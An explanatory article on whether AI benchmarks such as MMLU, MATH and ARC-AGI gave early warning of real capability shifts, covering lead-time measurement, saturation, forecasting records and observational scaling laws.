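# Which AI benchmarks gave early warning of real capability changes

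## What it means for a benchmark to give early warning

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, software bugs, mathematics problems or whole pieces of paid work, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. AI companies publish scores when they release a new model, and investors, officials and researchers treat them as signs of what AI will soon do outside the test. A benchmark gives early warning if its score changes before a real change in what AI can do outside the test, and early enough to be useful.

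Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) is a fair guide to what people hope to learn from benchmarks. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks. Its questions include whether AI can do a whole job instead of narrow tasks within one, how far the trailing developers lag behind the leaders, and whether AI can come up with new ideas. Two of the nine are about early warning, and the first of these concerns economic impact. Epoch says the "ChatGPT moment" came once AI could hold a reasonably coherent conversation about almost any topic, and the "Claude Code moment" (after Anthropic's programming tool) once it could make a fair attempt at almost any coding task. It would like benchmarks for the abilities that might bring the next such moment. The second concerns AI research itself. AI systems that could do this research might build better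 systems, which would build better ones again, and Epoch expects a comprehensive set of tests to serve as a leading indicator of such runaway growth.

Governments have a similar need. In a study for the policy institute RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise planners to decide in advance which developments would trigger a review of their assumptions. For example, if AI systems became able to complete several-week software projects on their own, planners who had assumed slow progress would have to reconsider that assumption.

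### Why a score is not a capability

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, the task is grade-school math word problems, the metric is exact agreement with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence for the claim people want to make with it. Construct validity is often weak, or at least unexamined. Of the 445 benchmarks in the paper's review, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only about half came with any evidence of construct validity.

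GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that resist a web search, illustrates the problem. Tom Adamczewski and Greg Burnham discuss it in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast conversation among people who build benchmarks. If told in 2020 that AI would solve such questions, Adamczewski would have predicted "much, much bigger effects" on the economy and society than the world saw when models scored around 50%. Burnham replies that people expected too much. A high GPQA score shows that a model can answer self-contained science questions of that kind, but not how much this helps a working scientist. Burnham also thinks the effects were large if one counts the investment and revenue that followed.

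These positions are compatible. GPQA may have given early warning of one change (people getting sound answers to expert questions from a chatbot) but not of another (faster science). Anyone measuring a benchmark's lead therefore has to specify the change before looking at the dates.

In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton report a more general explanation from Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests advanced AI models. She says benchmarks are cleaner and more contained than the real world, so scores tend to overstate what a model can do in a real job. The gap between scores and job performance was still there in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November report in which six models, including the top two on Epoch's index of benchmark results, attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

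### The lead-time rule

The frontier score on a benchmark is the best score that any publicly known model had reached by a given date. It never falls, and it rises only when somebody publishes a better result, so on a chart it looks like a staircase.

The lead-time rule uses two dates from that staircase. The first-rise date is when the frontier score first reached ten percentage points above what blind guessing would score. That threshold is 35% on a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing scores 25%, and 10% on a test with open answers, where guessing scores zero. The halfway date is when the frontier score first reached 50%. If scores had already passed one of these thresholds when the benchmark was published, its publication date is used instead, because the benchmark could not have given a signal before it existed.

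A capability shift is a dated change in what AI does outside tests. The evidence for it must be something other than a benchmark score: sales or usage figures, a documented cyberattack, a theorem that mathematicians accept, or a trial of workers with and without AI. Otherwise the comparison would only show that two tests rise together. The lead time is the number of months from either benchmark date to the shift. Suppose the first-rise date is January 2024, the halfway date is October 2024 and the shift comes in April 2025. The lead is 15 months from the first rise and 6 months from the halfway date. If the shift had come in July 2024 instead, the lead from the halfway date would be minus 3 months. A benchmark is leading if it moved before the shift, coincident if it moved with the shift, lagging if it moved afterward, and noisy if it has no stable relation to the shift.

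The way companies publish scores biases these results. They usually announce scores when a product comes out, and, as Cotra points out in Mogensen and Stockton's account, a company could be holding a much stronger model in private. The public then gets its warning late. If the warning and the model arrive on the same day, a test that tracked the capability for months inside the company looks coincident to outsiders. Cotra would have companies publish their best internal scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. The dates also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and computing time to get a model's best performance. More elicitation can raise the score of an unchanged model, so the date when scores first rise depends partly on when testers put in that effort.

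A positive lead time doesn't show that the signal helped anyone, so a second test is whether someone drew the right conclusion at the time, in a dated statement, or the pattern became clear only in hindsight. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that cybersecurity benchmarks had pointed to this kind of attack, but it appeared the day after OpenAI reported the attack. Even if the argument is correct, evidence of a warning would have to be a forecast from an earlier month. Such forecasts are scarce, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts, those whose outcome is now known, among the field's main weaknesses. People can also draw a conclusion in time and be wrong, as anyone who shared Adamczewski's expectations of GPQA was.

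### Why the middle of the scale carries the information

A warning requires the score to move when capability does, and how far it moves depends on where it already stands. The usual way to describe this comes from educational testing. It gives the expected score p, as a fraction between 0 and 1, by a logistic curve:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the AI model's capability, b is the test's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the test's steepness. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and p is one half. So if guessing would score zero, the halfway date is the day the best public model's capability reached the test's difficulty. The curve is nearly flat at both extremes, close to 0 when θ is far below b and close to 1 when θ is far above it.

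The slope of the curve is the change in score for each unit of capability. Differentiating p with respect to θ gives a·exp(−a(θ − b)) divided by (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))². One factor of 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) is simply p, and what remains beside a is 1 − p, so:

slope = a·p(1 − p)

If a = 1, the slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 at 95%, so the same small gain in capability moves the score about five times less at 95%. A gain of 0.2 units raises a score of 50% to 55%, but raises a score of 95% to only about 96%. The curve is symmetrical, so the same gain raises a score of 5% to only about 6%.

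Chance error also shrinks towards the ends of the scale, but this only partly offsets the flatter slope. A score of p on n questions has a standard error of roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). With 200 questions, that is 3.5 percentage points at a score of 50% and 1.5 points at 95%. Between those scores, the error falls by a factor of 2.3 and the slope by a factor of 5.3, so a test at 95% would need about five times as many questions to detect the same small gain in ability equally well. Benchmark builders seldom estimate even the chance error. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

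When a test is much too hard, scores stay at the floor even as models improve a great deal, so an observer cannot tell a model that is close to succeeding from one that is far from it. Saturation is the same failure at the other end of the scale, where top scores are so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates strong models. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, and they become less informative before they saturate. Models learn to answer the easy questions first, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes, which leaves a shrinking share of questions that still distinguish between them.

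Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on 60 language benchmarks with the likely measurement error, and rated 29 of the benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. That count is rough, partly because their index also rates hard tests as saturated when the leading models have similar low scores, a condition they prefer to call stagnation. A different assumption about error also moved most of the benchmarks into another saturation band, though their ranking stayed much the same. Secret test questions made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. GPQA lasted about that long, from late 2023 to the winter of 2025, and Burnham regards it as a success.

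The steeper a test's curve, the less notice it can give. On the curve above, the 10% mark lies 2.2/a units of capability below the 50% mark. If capability grows at a steady rate, doubling a halves the time between the first-rise and halfway dates. Scores on a very steep test can go from near zero to 50% in a few months, which leaves little time for anyone who waits for a clear rise before acting. Guessing also tends to bring the two dates closer together. On a four-option test the curve starts at 25%, and with a = 1 the 35% and 50% marks are about 1.2 units apart, compared with 2.2 units between the 10% and 50% marks on an open-answer test of the same steepness.

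Capability still has no natural unit. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that scores can loosely rank models and mark milestones but cannot measure the distance between models, because the choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. A 20-point jump might reflect a broad advance or one new skill that solves many similar problems. Counting in months avoids part of this problem because the rule uses scores only to fix dates, but a different mix of tasks would still have changed the date on which scores crossed 50%. Researchers can also combine many benchmarks into one scale, as in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, but the combined scale has most of the same limits as the individual benchmarks.

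### How a lead can be illusory

Nearly all benchmark scores rise over time, so nearly any of them will have risen before a given event. A benchmark therefore deserves credit for a warning only if it predicted the event better than the date alone would have. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at one setting of reasoning effort) that had scores on all twelve of the study's benchmarks on a July 2026 leaderboard. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and release date alone accounted for half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores.

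There are also few independent shifts to test benchmarks against, such as the arrival of conversational chatbots and of coding agents. Benchmarks that rose before the same shift do not each count as a separate confirmation. Lizka guesses that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be worth "something like 3 data points".

After a capability change, people tend to pick out the benchmarks that seemed to predict it. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports from major developers. With scores on so many benchmarks passing 50% on different dates, a few will pass it at the right time to look like a warning of almost any event.

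Developers train towards the tests they know. Epoch AI calls it "benchmaxxing" when companies pursue high scores while their models lag at the underlying ability. Contamination, where a benchmark's tasks or answers end up in the training data, can also inflate a score unintentionally. An inflated score will look like an early warning if the real ability arrives a year later.

Finally, the shift may have no clear date. ChatGPT has a release day, but coherent conversation developed gradually, and a "Claude Code moment" could mean the month the tool appeared, the month programmers adopted it or the month its revenue began to rise sharply. The solution is to give the shift a range of dates and calculate the lead time from both ends. If the shift came between March and September and the halfway date was in June, the lead time is between minus 3 and plus 3 months, which doesn't show whether the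 benchmark led or lagged.

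## Exams and puzzles of 2020 to 2024: MMLU, MATH and ARC-AGI

Between 2020 and 2024, people arguing about how fast AI was improving repeatedly cited three tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, MATH of competition problems, and ARC-AGI of grid puzzles meant to resist memorisation. Scores on all three have since risen most of the way to the maximum, so we can compare each rise with two capability shifts, the arrival of useful chatbots and the arrival of reasoning models.

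Useful chatbots arrived on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had a million users within a week, so mass use began almost immediately. The arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer, is harder to date. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and showed test results for a stronger model, o3, in December. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download. Reasoning models therefore became available between September 2024 and January 2025, but most people took much longer to use them. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025), the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, cited an OpenAI figure that only about 10% of ChatGPT's free users had ever tried its "thinking" mode.

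### MMLU and the arrival of chatbots

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, each with four options. Many came from practice material for real exams. One easy question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100 (the answer is 76). A legal question is whether a salesman can recover damages after he ignores a "no trespassing" sign and sets off an explosive that a hermit has buried in the driveway. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the paper estimates, partly by educated guess, that experts would score 89.8%.

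On MMLU, the three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 25%, no better than guessing, while the largest scored 43.9%. This was an early example of an ability that appears suddenly with scale. With a few solved examples in the prompt and no extra training for the test, DeepMind's Gopher reached 60.0% in December 2021, its Chinchilla reached 67.5% in March 2022, and OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023.

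By the spring of 2022, MMLU scores showed that the best models knew a good deal about a wide range of subjects. ChatGPT brought that knowledge to the public eight months later, but knowledge was only one reason it found a mass audience. GPT-3 had much of the knowledge that MMLU tests and had been available to programmers since 2020, without becoming widely popular. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on human feedback, so that it answered requests instead of continuing a text, and had put it on a free web page, and MMLU measures neither change. MMLU was even less useful for predicting the next shift, which came with o1-preview, because GPT-4 had already scored within four points of the expert estimate 18 months earlier.

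### The forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned

MATH appeared in March 2021, with 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. In one, the solver must work out how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. There are six pairs of different colours and one yellow pair, so the answer is seven. The solver gets no list of options. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. MATH's creators noted that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and thought substantial progress would need better algorithms.

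Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley who had helped create both tests, wanted to know how fast scores would rise. In August 2021 his group commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, or about $80 per participant.

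| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had expected a MATH score of about 52% in 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast, but a model reached that score three years early. The small prizes probably don't explain the error, because Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and the 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. Steinhardt concluded that AI capabilities had advanced faster than forecasters expected and robustness more slowly. He also suspected that most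 machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters.

The size of the MATH error was partly luck. On the day the forecasts came due, Google published a score of 50.3% from a model called Minerva, when the previous best was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the forecasts would have been too high instead of too low.

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), after an hour's exercise with his research group. Scores on MATH had risen about 2.9 points a month since its release. At that rate they would reach 85% by June 2023. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early gain, and at 60% of the old rate MATH scores would reach only 71%. After weighing other evidence, he settled on a median of 73% for MATH and about 82% for MMLU. The actual scores were 69.6% and 86.4%,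 both well inside his ranges. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters again put MMLU far too low. Steinhardt now had more faith in experts, provided they made formal numerical forecasts instead of offering opinions in conversation.

### Whether the jump in MATH was a sign of reasoning ability

Minerva's score rose more than two years before the first reasoning models, and the causes Steinhardt described in July 2022 look significant in hindsight. Google had trained the model on more mathematical text and prompted it to write out its steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Google also had Minerva attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer. This majority vote added almost 17 points, so Minerva would have scored only about 33% with one attempt per problem.

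A smaller version of Minerva solved 68% or more of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, about 25 points above its score with majority voting. The model could often find a correct solution but not identify it as correct, so more computation at answer time could raise its score. Reasoning models take advantage of this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, traces o1 to early chain-of-thought research.

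There are good reasons not to call this a warning of reasoning models, though. Minerva was specialized for mathematics, so its jump did not show that general models could reason about unfamiliar things. Steinhardt saw how much room for improvement remained, but he used this to predict the next year's MATH score, not a new kind of model. The lead time is also too long to set MATH apart from other benchmarks that were rising in 2022. People could usefully have learned that year that progress was faster than they thought and that using more computation to answer a question improved results, but they could not have told from the score when companies would build that into a general product.

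### ARC-AGI from 2019 to o3

François Chollet, an AI researcher, released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019 because he thought other tests rewarded skills that a system could acquire in advance. Each puzzle has its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, every red dot gains a yellow cell at each of its four corners, every blue dot gains an orange cell on each of its four sides, and dots of other colours stay as they are. Most people find these puzzles easy. In the original tests of the private set, two people scored 97% and 98%.

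Scores on ARC-AGI stayed low for years. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% and that the winner of a 2020 competition scored 20% with a program that searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. By the end of 2023 the record was 33%. Chollet and his colleagues took this as evidence that progress towards general intelligence had stalled. ARC-AGI scores reflected almost none of the change in chatbots over the same period, when they went from a curiosity for programmers to a mass product.

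ARC-AGI scores began to rise in 2024. GPT-4o scored 5% when it answered directly. In June the researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised its score to 43% by having it write thousands of small programs for each puzzle, test them on the example pairs and use the best ones. Other teams briefly retrained a model on each puzzle's examples before it answered, and the best of them had reached 55.5% when the year's competition closed in November. o1-preview scored 18% with a single attempt. o3, announced on 20 December, scored 75.7% within the $10,000 spending limit of ARC Prize's public leaderboard and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the benchmark's history as five years of small gains followed by a six-month breakthrough.

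### The argument over what o3's score meant

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called o3's result a genuine breakthrough. In his view, an ordinary language model is a store of small programs learned from human text. It can fetch and run one that fits the prompt, but it cannot combine them into a new program for a new problem. That would explain why GPT-4o scored only five points higher than GPT-3 despite the extra scale. Chollet thought o3 overcame this limit by searching through possible chains of reasoning for one that solved the puzzle, though he acknowledged that he was speculating about a system OpenAI had not described. He also said that o3 was not a general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

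However, six months before o3's result, Greenblatt had got more than halfway to its score by building a search around an ordinary model. This supports Chollet's belief in search, but it also means that part of the change came before o3. As with Minerva, the useful sign was the gap between a model's score with one attempt and its score with many, which was 38 points in June 2024.

The most obvious objection to o3's score was its cost. ARC Prize now estimates about $26 a puzzle for the cheaper setting and $4,560 for the expensive one, which made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. A person would solve one for about $5. But the price fell quickly. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 75% at about $0.49 a puzzle. That is about 50 times cheaper than o3's cheaper setting on ARC Prize's current estimate, and about 400 times cheaper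 on the post's figure of $200. The high cost in 2024 was therefore a reason to expect a delay of about a year before wide use, but it didn't justify dismissing the score.

The objection about training is harder to settle. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich called the result a very impressive leap, but in *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning* he also warned that outsiders knew little about how o1 and o3 worked. In Chollet's favour, the public puzzles are meant for practice, and the puzzles that set the score were not public. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 had no direct training on the puzzles and still scored 53%. But that was a different model using less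 computing power, so the 23-point drop from the cheaper December result doesn't show how much the training had helped.

A high score on ARC-AGI does not prove general reasoning in a system built for the puzzles. In 2025 a network that could do nothing else scored 45% on the original ARC-AGI with only seven million parameters, thousands of times fewer than an ordinary chatbot has. The brute-force programs entered in 2020 would have scored 49% if pooled. A high score means more when a general-purpose model achieves it without special preparation, a condition that the version of o3 tested in December 2024 only partly met.

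### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize published a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The released version of o3 scored under 3% on it. By December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54.2%. ARC Prize suspected that some of this improvement came from familiarity with the format. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3 used the correct numbers for ARC's colours without being given them. AI companies could have generated huge numbers of similar puzzles for training, which would make even secret test puzzles less novel.

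ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score for each level is the human number of moves divided by the model's number, squared. A model that finished every level in five times as many moves as a person would score only 4%, so a model could score near zero and still have considerable partial ability. At launch the best model scored 0.5%, and on 1 May ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two newest models.

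ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that later in 2026 the model scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own written notes between moves, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning. Once a model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more moves than people even after they could win. This efficiency helps explain how the score could rise from near zero to near 100% in a few months. ARC Prize calls the result a step change in capability but not general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

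A new version of a benchmark can change what the test measures, so scores on the three versions of ARC-AGI should not be joined into one long trend. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to link MMLU to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models with scores on both. A slope of 1 would mean that the new test behaved like the old one with a constant shift in difficulty. The slope was 0.98 on a log-odds scale and 1.31 in percentage points, so whether the shift looked constant depended on the scale. Of the three ARC-AGI versions, the comparison below therefore includes only the original.

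### Lead times

The table gives the lead in months, measured from the first-rise date and then from the halfway date. ARC-AGI has two rows because programs written for the puzzles scored well long before general-purpose models did.

| Test | First-rise date | Halfway date | Lead on chatbots | Lead on reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | September 2020 to December 2021 | 26; 11 to 26 | 48 to 52; 33 to 52 |
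| MATH | June 2022 | June 2022 | 5; 5 | 27 to 31; 27 to 31 |
| ARC-AGI, any system | May 2020 | November 2024 | 30; −24 | 52 to 56; −2 to 2 |
| ARC-AGI, general-purpose models | June 2024 | December 2024 | −19; −25 | 3 to 7; −3 to 1 |

MMLU's first-rise date is its publication date, because GPT-3 already scored above 35%. Its halfway date is uncertain. A version of GPT-3 with extra training scored 53.9%, but the leaderboard dates that entry by the model's release, which was before the test existed. Gopher is the first clearly dated score above 50%. With either date, MMLU was a sign of broad knowledge most of a year or more before chatbots arrived. MATH had a five-month lead on chatbots, but skill at competition problems had little to do with ChatGPT's appeal. MATH's longer lead on reasoning models has a more plausible mechanism, which is chain-of-thought prompting and repeated attempts.

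Among general-purpose models, the first rise in ARC-AGI scores came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared in June 2024 and scored 14%. Under the heading "predictive power", the ARC Prize Foundation describes ARC-AGI as the only benchmark that precisely identified the arrival of this kind of reasoning. The dates support the claim about identification much better than the one about prediction, because the top score passed 50% while reasoning models were arriving, not before. Only OpenAI and its testers could use the model that achieved this. Among released models, the top score did not pass 50% until April 2025, three to seven months after the shift to reasoning models.

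## Observational scaling laws and a 2025 forecast of agent skills

Steinhardt forecast MATH scores mainly by extending the trend in earlier MATH scores. There is no trend to extend when a test is so hard that every model still scores near zero, and a warning would be most useful on those tests. An observational scaling law predicts a model's score on a hard test from its scores on easier ones, with a formula fitted to models that companies have already released. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced the method in May 2024 in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues used a related method to forecast how AI agents (models that work through a task over many steps with software tools) would score on three difficult benchmarks in January 2026. That date has passed, so we can compare most of the forecasts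 with what happened.

### How the method works

An ordinary scaling law relates a model's error to its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A developer trains one model at several sizes, plots the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of compute, then fits a line and extends it. The line holds only within a family, a set of models that share a recipe and differ in size, such as Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Open families usually have only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable curve. Pooling families doesn't help, because models from different families differ in ability even at the same compute. BLOOM, for example, took more than four times as much compute as the smallest Llama 2 model but scored 31% on MMLU, while the Llama 2 model scored 44%.

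Ruan and colleagues supposed that model families differ only in this efficiency and otherwise share a few underlying abilities. To find those abilities, they made a table of the scores of 77 base models (models without extra training to follow instructions) from 21 families on eight benchmarks. These included MMLU, the school mathematics of GSM8K, the programming test HumanEval and several tests of common sense.

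They then compressed the table with principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the columns tend to rise and fall together, a few components can reproduce nearly the whole table. The first component accounted for almost 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, and Ruan and colleagues call it general capability. The second gives more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third to programming.

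A model's values on the three components form its capability vector, S. Three equations connect it to everything else:

B_i ≈ γ_i · S

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

log(Y/(1 − Y)) ≈ β · S + α

In the first equation, B_i is the model's score on easy benchmark i, and γ_i holds the weights that link this benchmark to the three abilities. The dot means that one multiplies matching entries and adds the results. In the second, C is training compute, and θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently family f turns compute into ability. Within each family the first component followed this straight line closely, with compute accounting for more than 90% of its variation. In the third, Y is the score on the hard task as a fraction, and β and α are fitted numbers. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so this is the logistic curve described earlier, with three abilities in place of one. (Ruan and colleagues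 write it for error instead of accuracy, which only reverses the signs.)

The second equation is optional. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but anyone can calculate the model's S from its benchmark scores and use it in the third equation. S also keeps changing at scales where scores on a single benchmark barely move. Small models score at chance on MMLU and large ones score near the maximum on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, but the first component rose smoothly across about five orders of magnitude of compute.

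### A worked example

Suppose that the hard task is GSM8K and that the model must answer without writing out its steps. After removing GSM8K from the table, Ruan and colleagues fitted a formula that amounts to this, with every score as a fraction:

log-odds = 1.53 MMLU + 1.30 ARC-C + 1.22 HellaSwag + 0.75 Winogrande + 0.16 TruthfulQA + 0.13 XWinograd + 1.92 HumanEval − 5.97

The smallest Llama 2 model scores 0.438, 0.531, 0.777, 0.740, 0.390, 0.755 and 0.128 on these seven tests. The weighted sum is 3.27, so the log-odds are 3.27 − 5.97 = −2.70 and the predicted score is 1/(1 + exp(2.70)), or about 6%. For the largest Llama 2 model, the same steps give log-odds of −1.58 and a predicted score of 17%.

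Predicting from compute gives nearly the same answer. For the Llama 2 family, the formula for the log-odds becomes 1.09 log₁₀ C − 4.77, with C in units of 10²¹ operations, so tenfold more compute adds 1.09. The smallest model used 84 units and the largest used 840, which again gives predictions of about 6% and 17%.

If the model writes out its reasoning first, the formula becomes 2.04 log₁₀ C − 5.53, which predicts 17% for the small model and 61% for the large one. So chain-of-thought prompting should add about 10 points for the small model and 44 for the large one. Ruan and colleagues fitted both formulas only to models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2. Someone with only weak models could therefore have predicted that this technique would help strong models much more.

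### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described some abilities as emergent. Small models scored near chance, larger ones suddenly did well, and nothing about the small models seemed to predict the change. If this holds generally, easy benchmarks can't give warning of hard skills.

Critics had two replies. The first, which Pimpale and colleagues attribute to Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, is that the scoring rule can produce a sudden jump. Suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, and only a fully correct answer counts. The score is then p³, so as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises from about 13% to 73%, although the underlying skill improves much less abruptly. The second reply is that the early studies included too few models. With five models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute, a steep but smooth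 curve looks like a sudden jump.

Ruan and colleagues had enough models to test the second reply. They took four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the two language tasks, they fitted curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the scores of the other 30. For arithmetic, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that, because too many of the 47 already had near-perfect scores. The scores followed smooth curves, and the researchers could often predict where they would rise from models that did only slightly better than chance. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse.

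The fitted formulas also show why the tasks had looked so abrupt. For three-digit subtraction, tenfold more compute in the Llama 2 family adds 5.50 to the log-odds of a correct answer. Going from 10% to 90% correct requires an increase of about 4.4, which takes only about six times as much compute. The middle and largest Llama 2 models differ more than fivefold in compute, so a family with that spacing could go from failure to success in one step. For word unscrambling, tenfold more compute adds only 2.00, so the same rise in accuracy takes about 160 times as much compute.

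This is good evidence that emergence on those tasks was steep but predictable. But on another task, writing words in phonetic script, the predicted curve didn't match the actual trend. The forecast for the Persian task is also less certain, because few models in the fitted group scored above chance. The method needs at least a few models that have begun to succeed, so it can't forecast performance on a task that every model fails completely.

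There is also reason to doubt Ruan and colleagues' view that the weights show which abilities matter for a task. In the formula for subtraction, XWinograd, a multilingual test of common sense, has by far the largest weight, but common sense is not a plausible explanation of how a model subtracts. When benchmarks are so strongly correlated, a formula can predict well even if its weights explain very little.

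### GPT-4's agent scores and the predictions made in advance

Ruan and colleagues also tried to predict agent skill, using two collections of multi-step tasks called AgentBench and AgentBoard. They withheld the top tenth of models (GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard) and fitted the formula to models weaker than GPT-3.5. The formula predicted the withheld models' scores closely, even though those scores were more than ten points above any in the fitted group. When they withheld a fifth of the models on AgentBench instead, the predictions were somewhat too low.

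One or two strong models per benchmark are too few to show that the formula is precise. GPT-4 was also already a year old, so this was a backtest, not a forecast. The bigger limitation for early warning is that the formula needs GPT-4's scores on the ordinary benchmarks as input. It can be used to estimate how well a model with those scores would perform as an agent, but not when such a model will arrive.

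In May 2024 the researchers published their fitted formulas as forecasts and promised to test them on later models. By 1 September they had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The formulas for the emergent tasks predicted the new models' performance well. The one for GSM8K without written reasoning was, in their words, "a bit off", though still better than a prediction from compute. They also got reasonable results on harder benchmarks, including GPQA and MATH, but they fitted those formulas after the fact and had to include stronger models in the fit.

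Publishing the formulas first rules out the most obvious way to cheat, which is to adjust the curve until it fits. Still, the test covered only about four months and ended just before OpenAI released o1-preview. The new models in the test were bigger and better versions of the kind the formulas already described.

### Six ways to forecast the best score

Pimpale and colleagues, from the research programme MATS and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to forecast dates as well as scores. They compared six methods. Each starts from either training compute or release date, and predicts the benchmark score either directly or through one of two measures of general capability. One measure is the first principal component of Ruan and colleagues. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where a model's rating rises when people prefer its answer to another model's.

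The routes through a general measure have two steps. For release date and Elo, they are:

Elo = c × date + d

score = 1/(1 + exp(−(e × Elo + f)))

The researchers wanted to forecast the frontier, so they fitted the straight line only to models that were the best available when released. They fitted the logistic curve to all models, assuming that a given Elo rating means the same for a frontier model as for any other.

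For the backtest, they used 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, sorted by date into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group to predict the second, then to the two oldest to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the best models in each period, on a scale where 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
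|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the first principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

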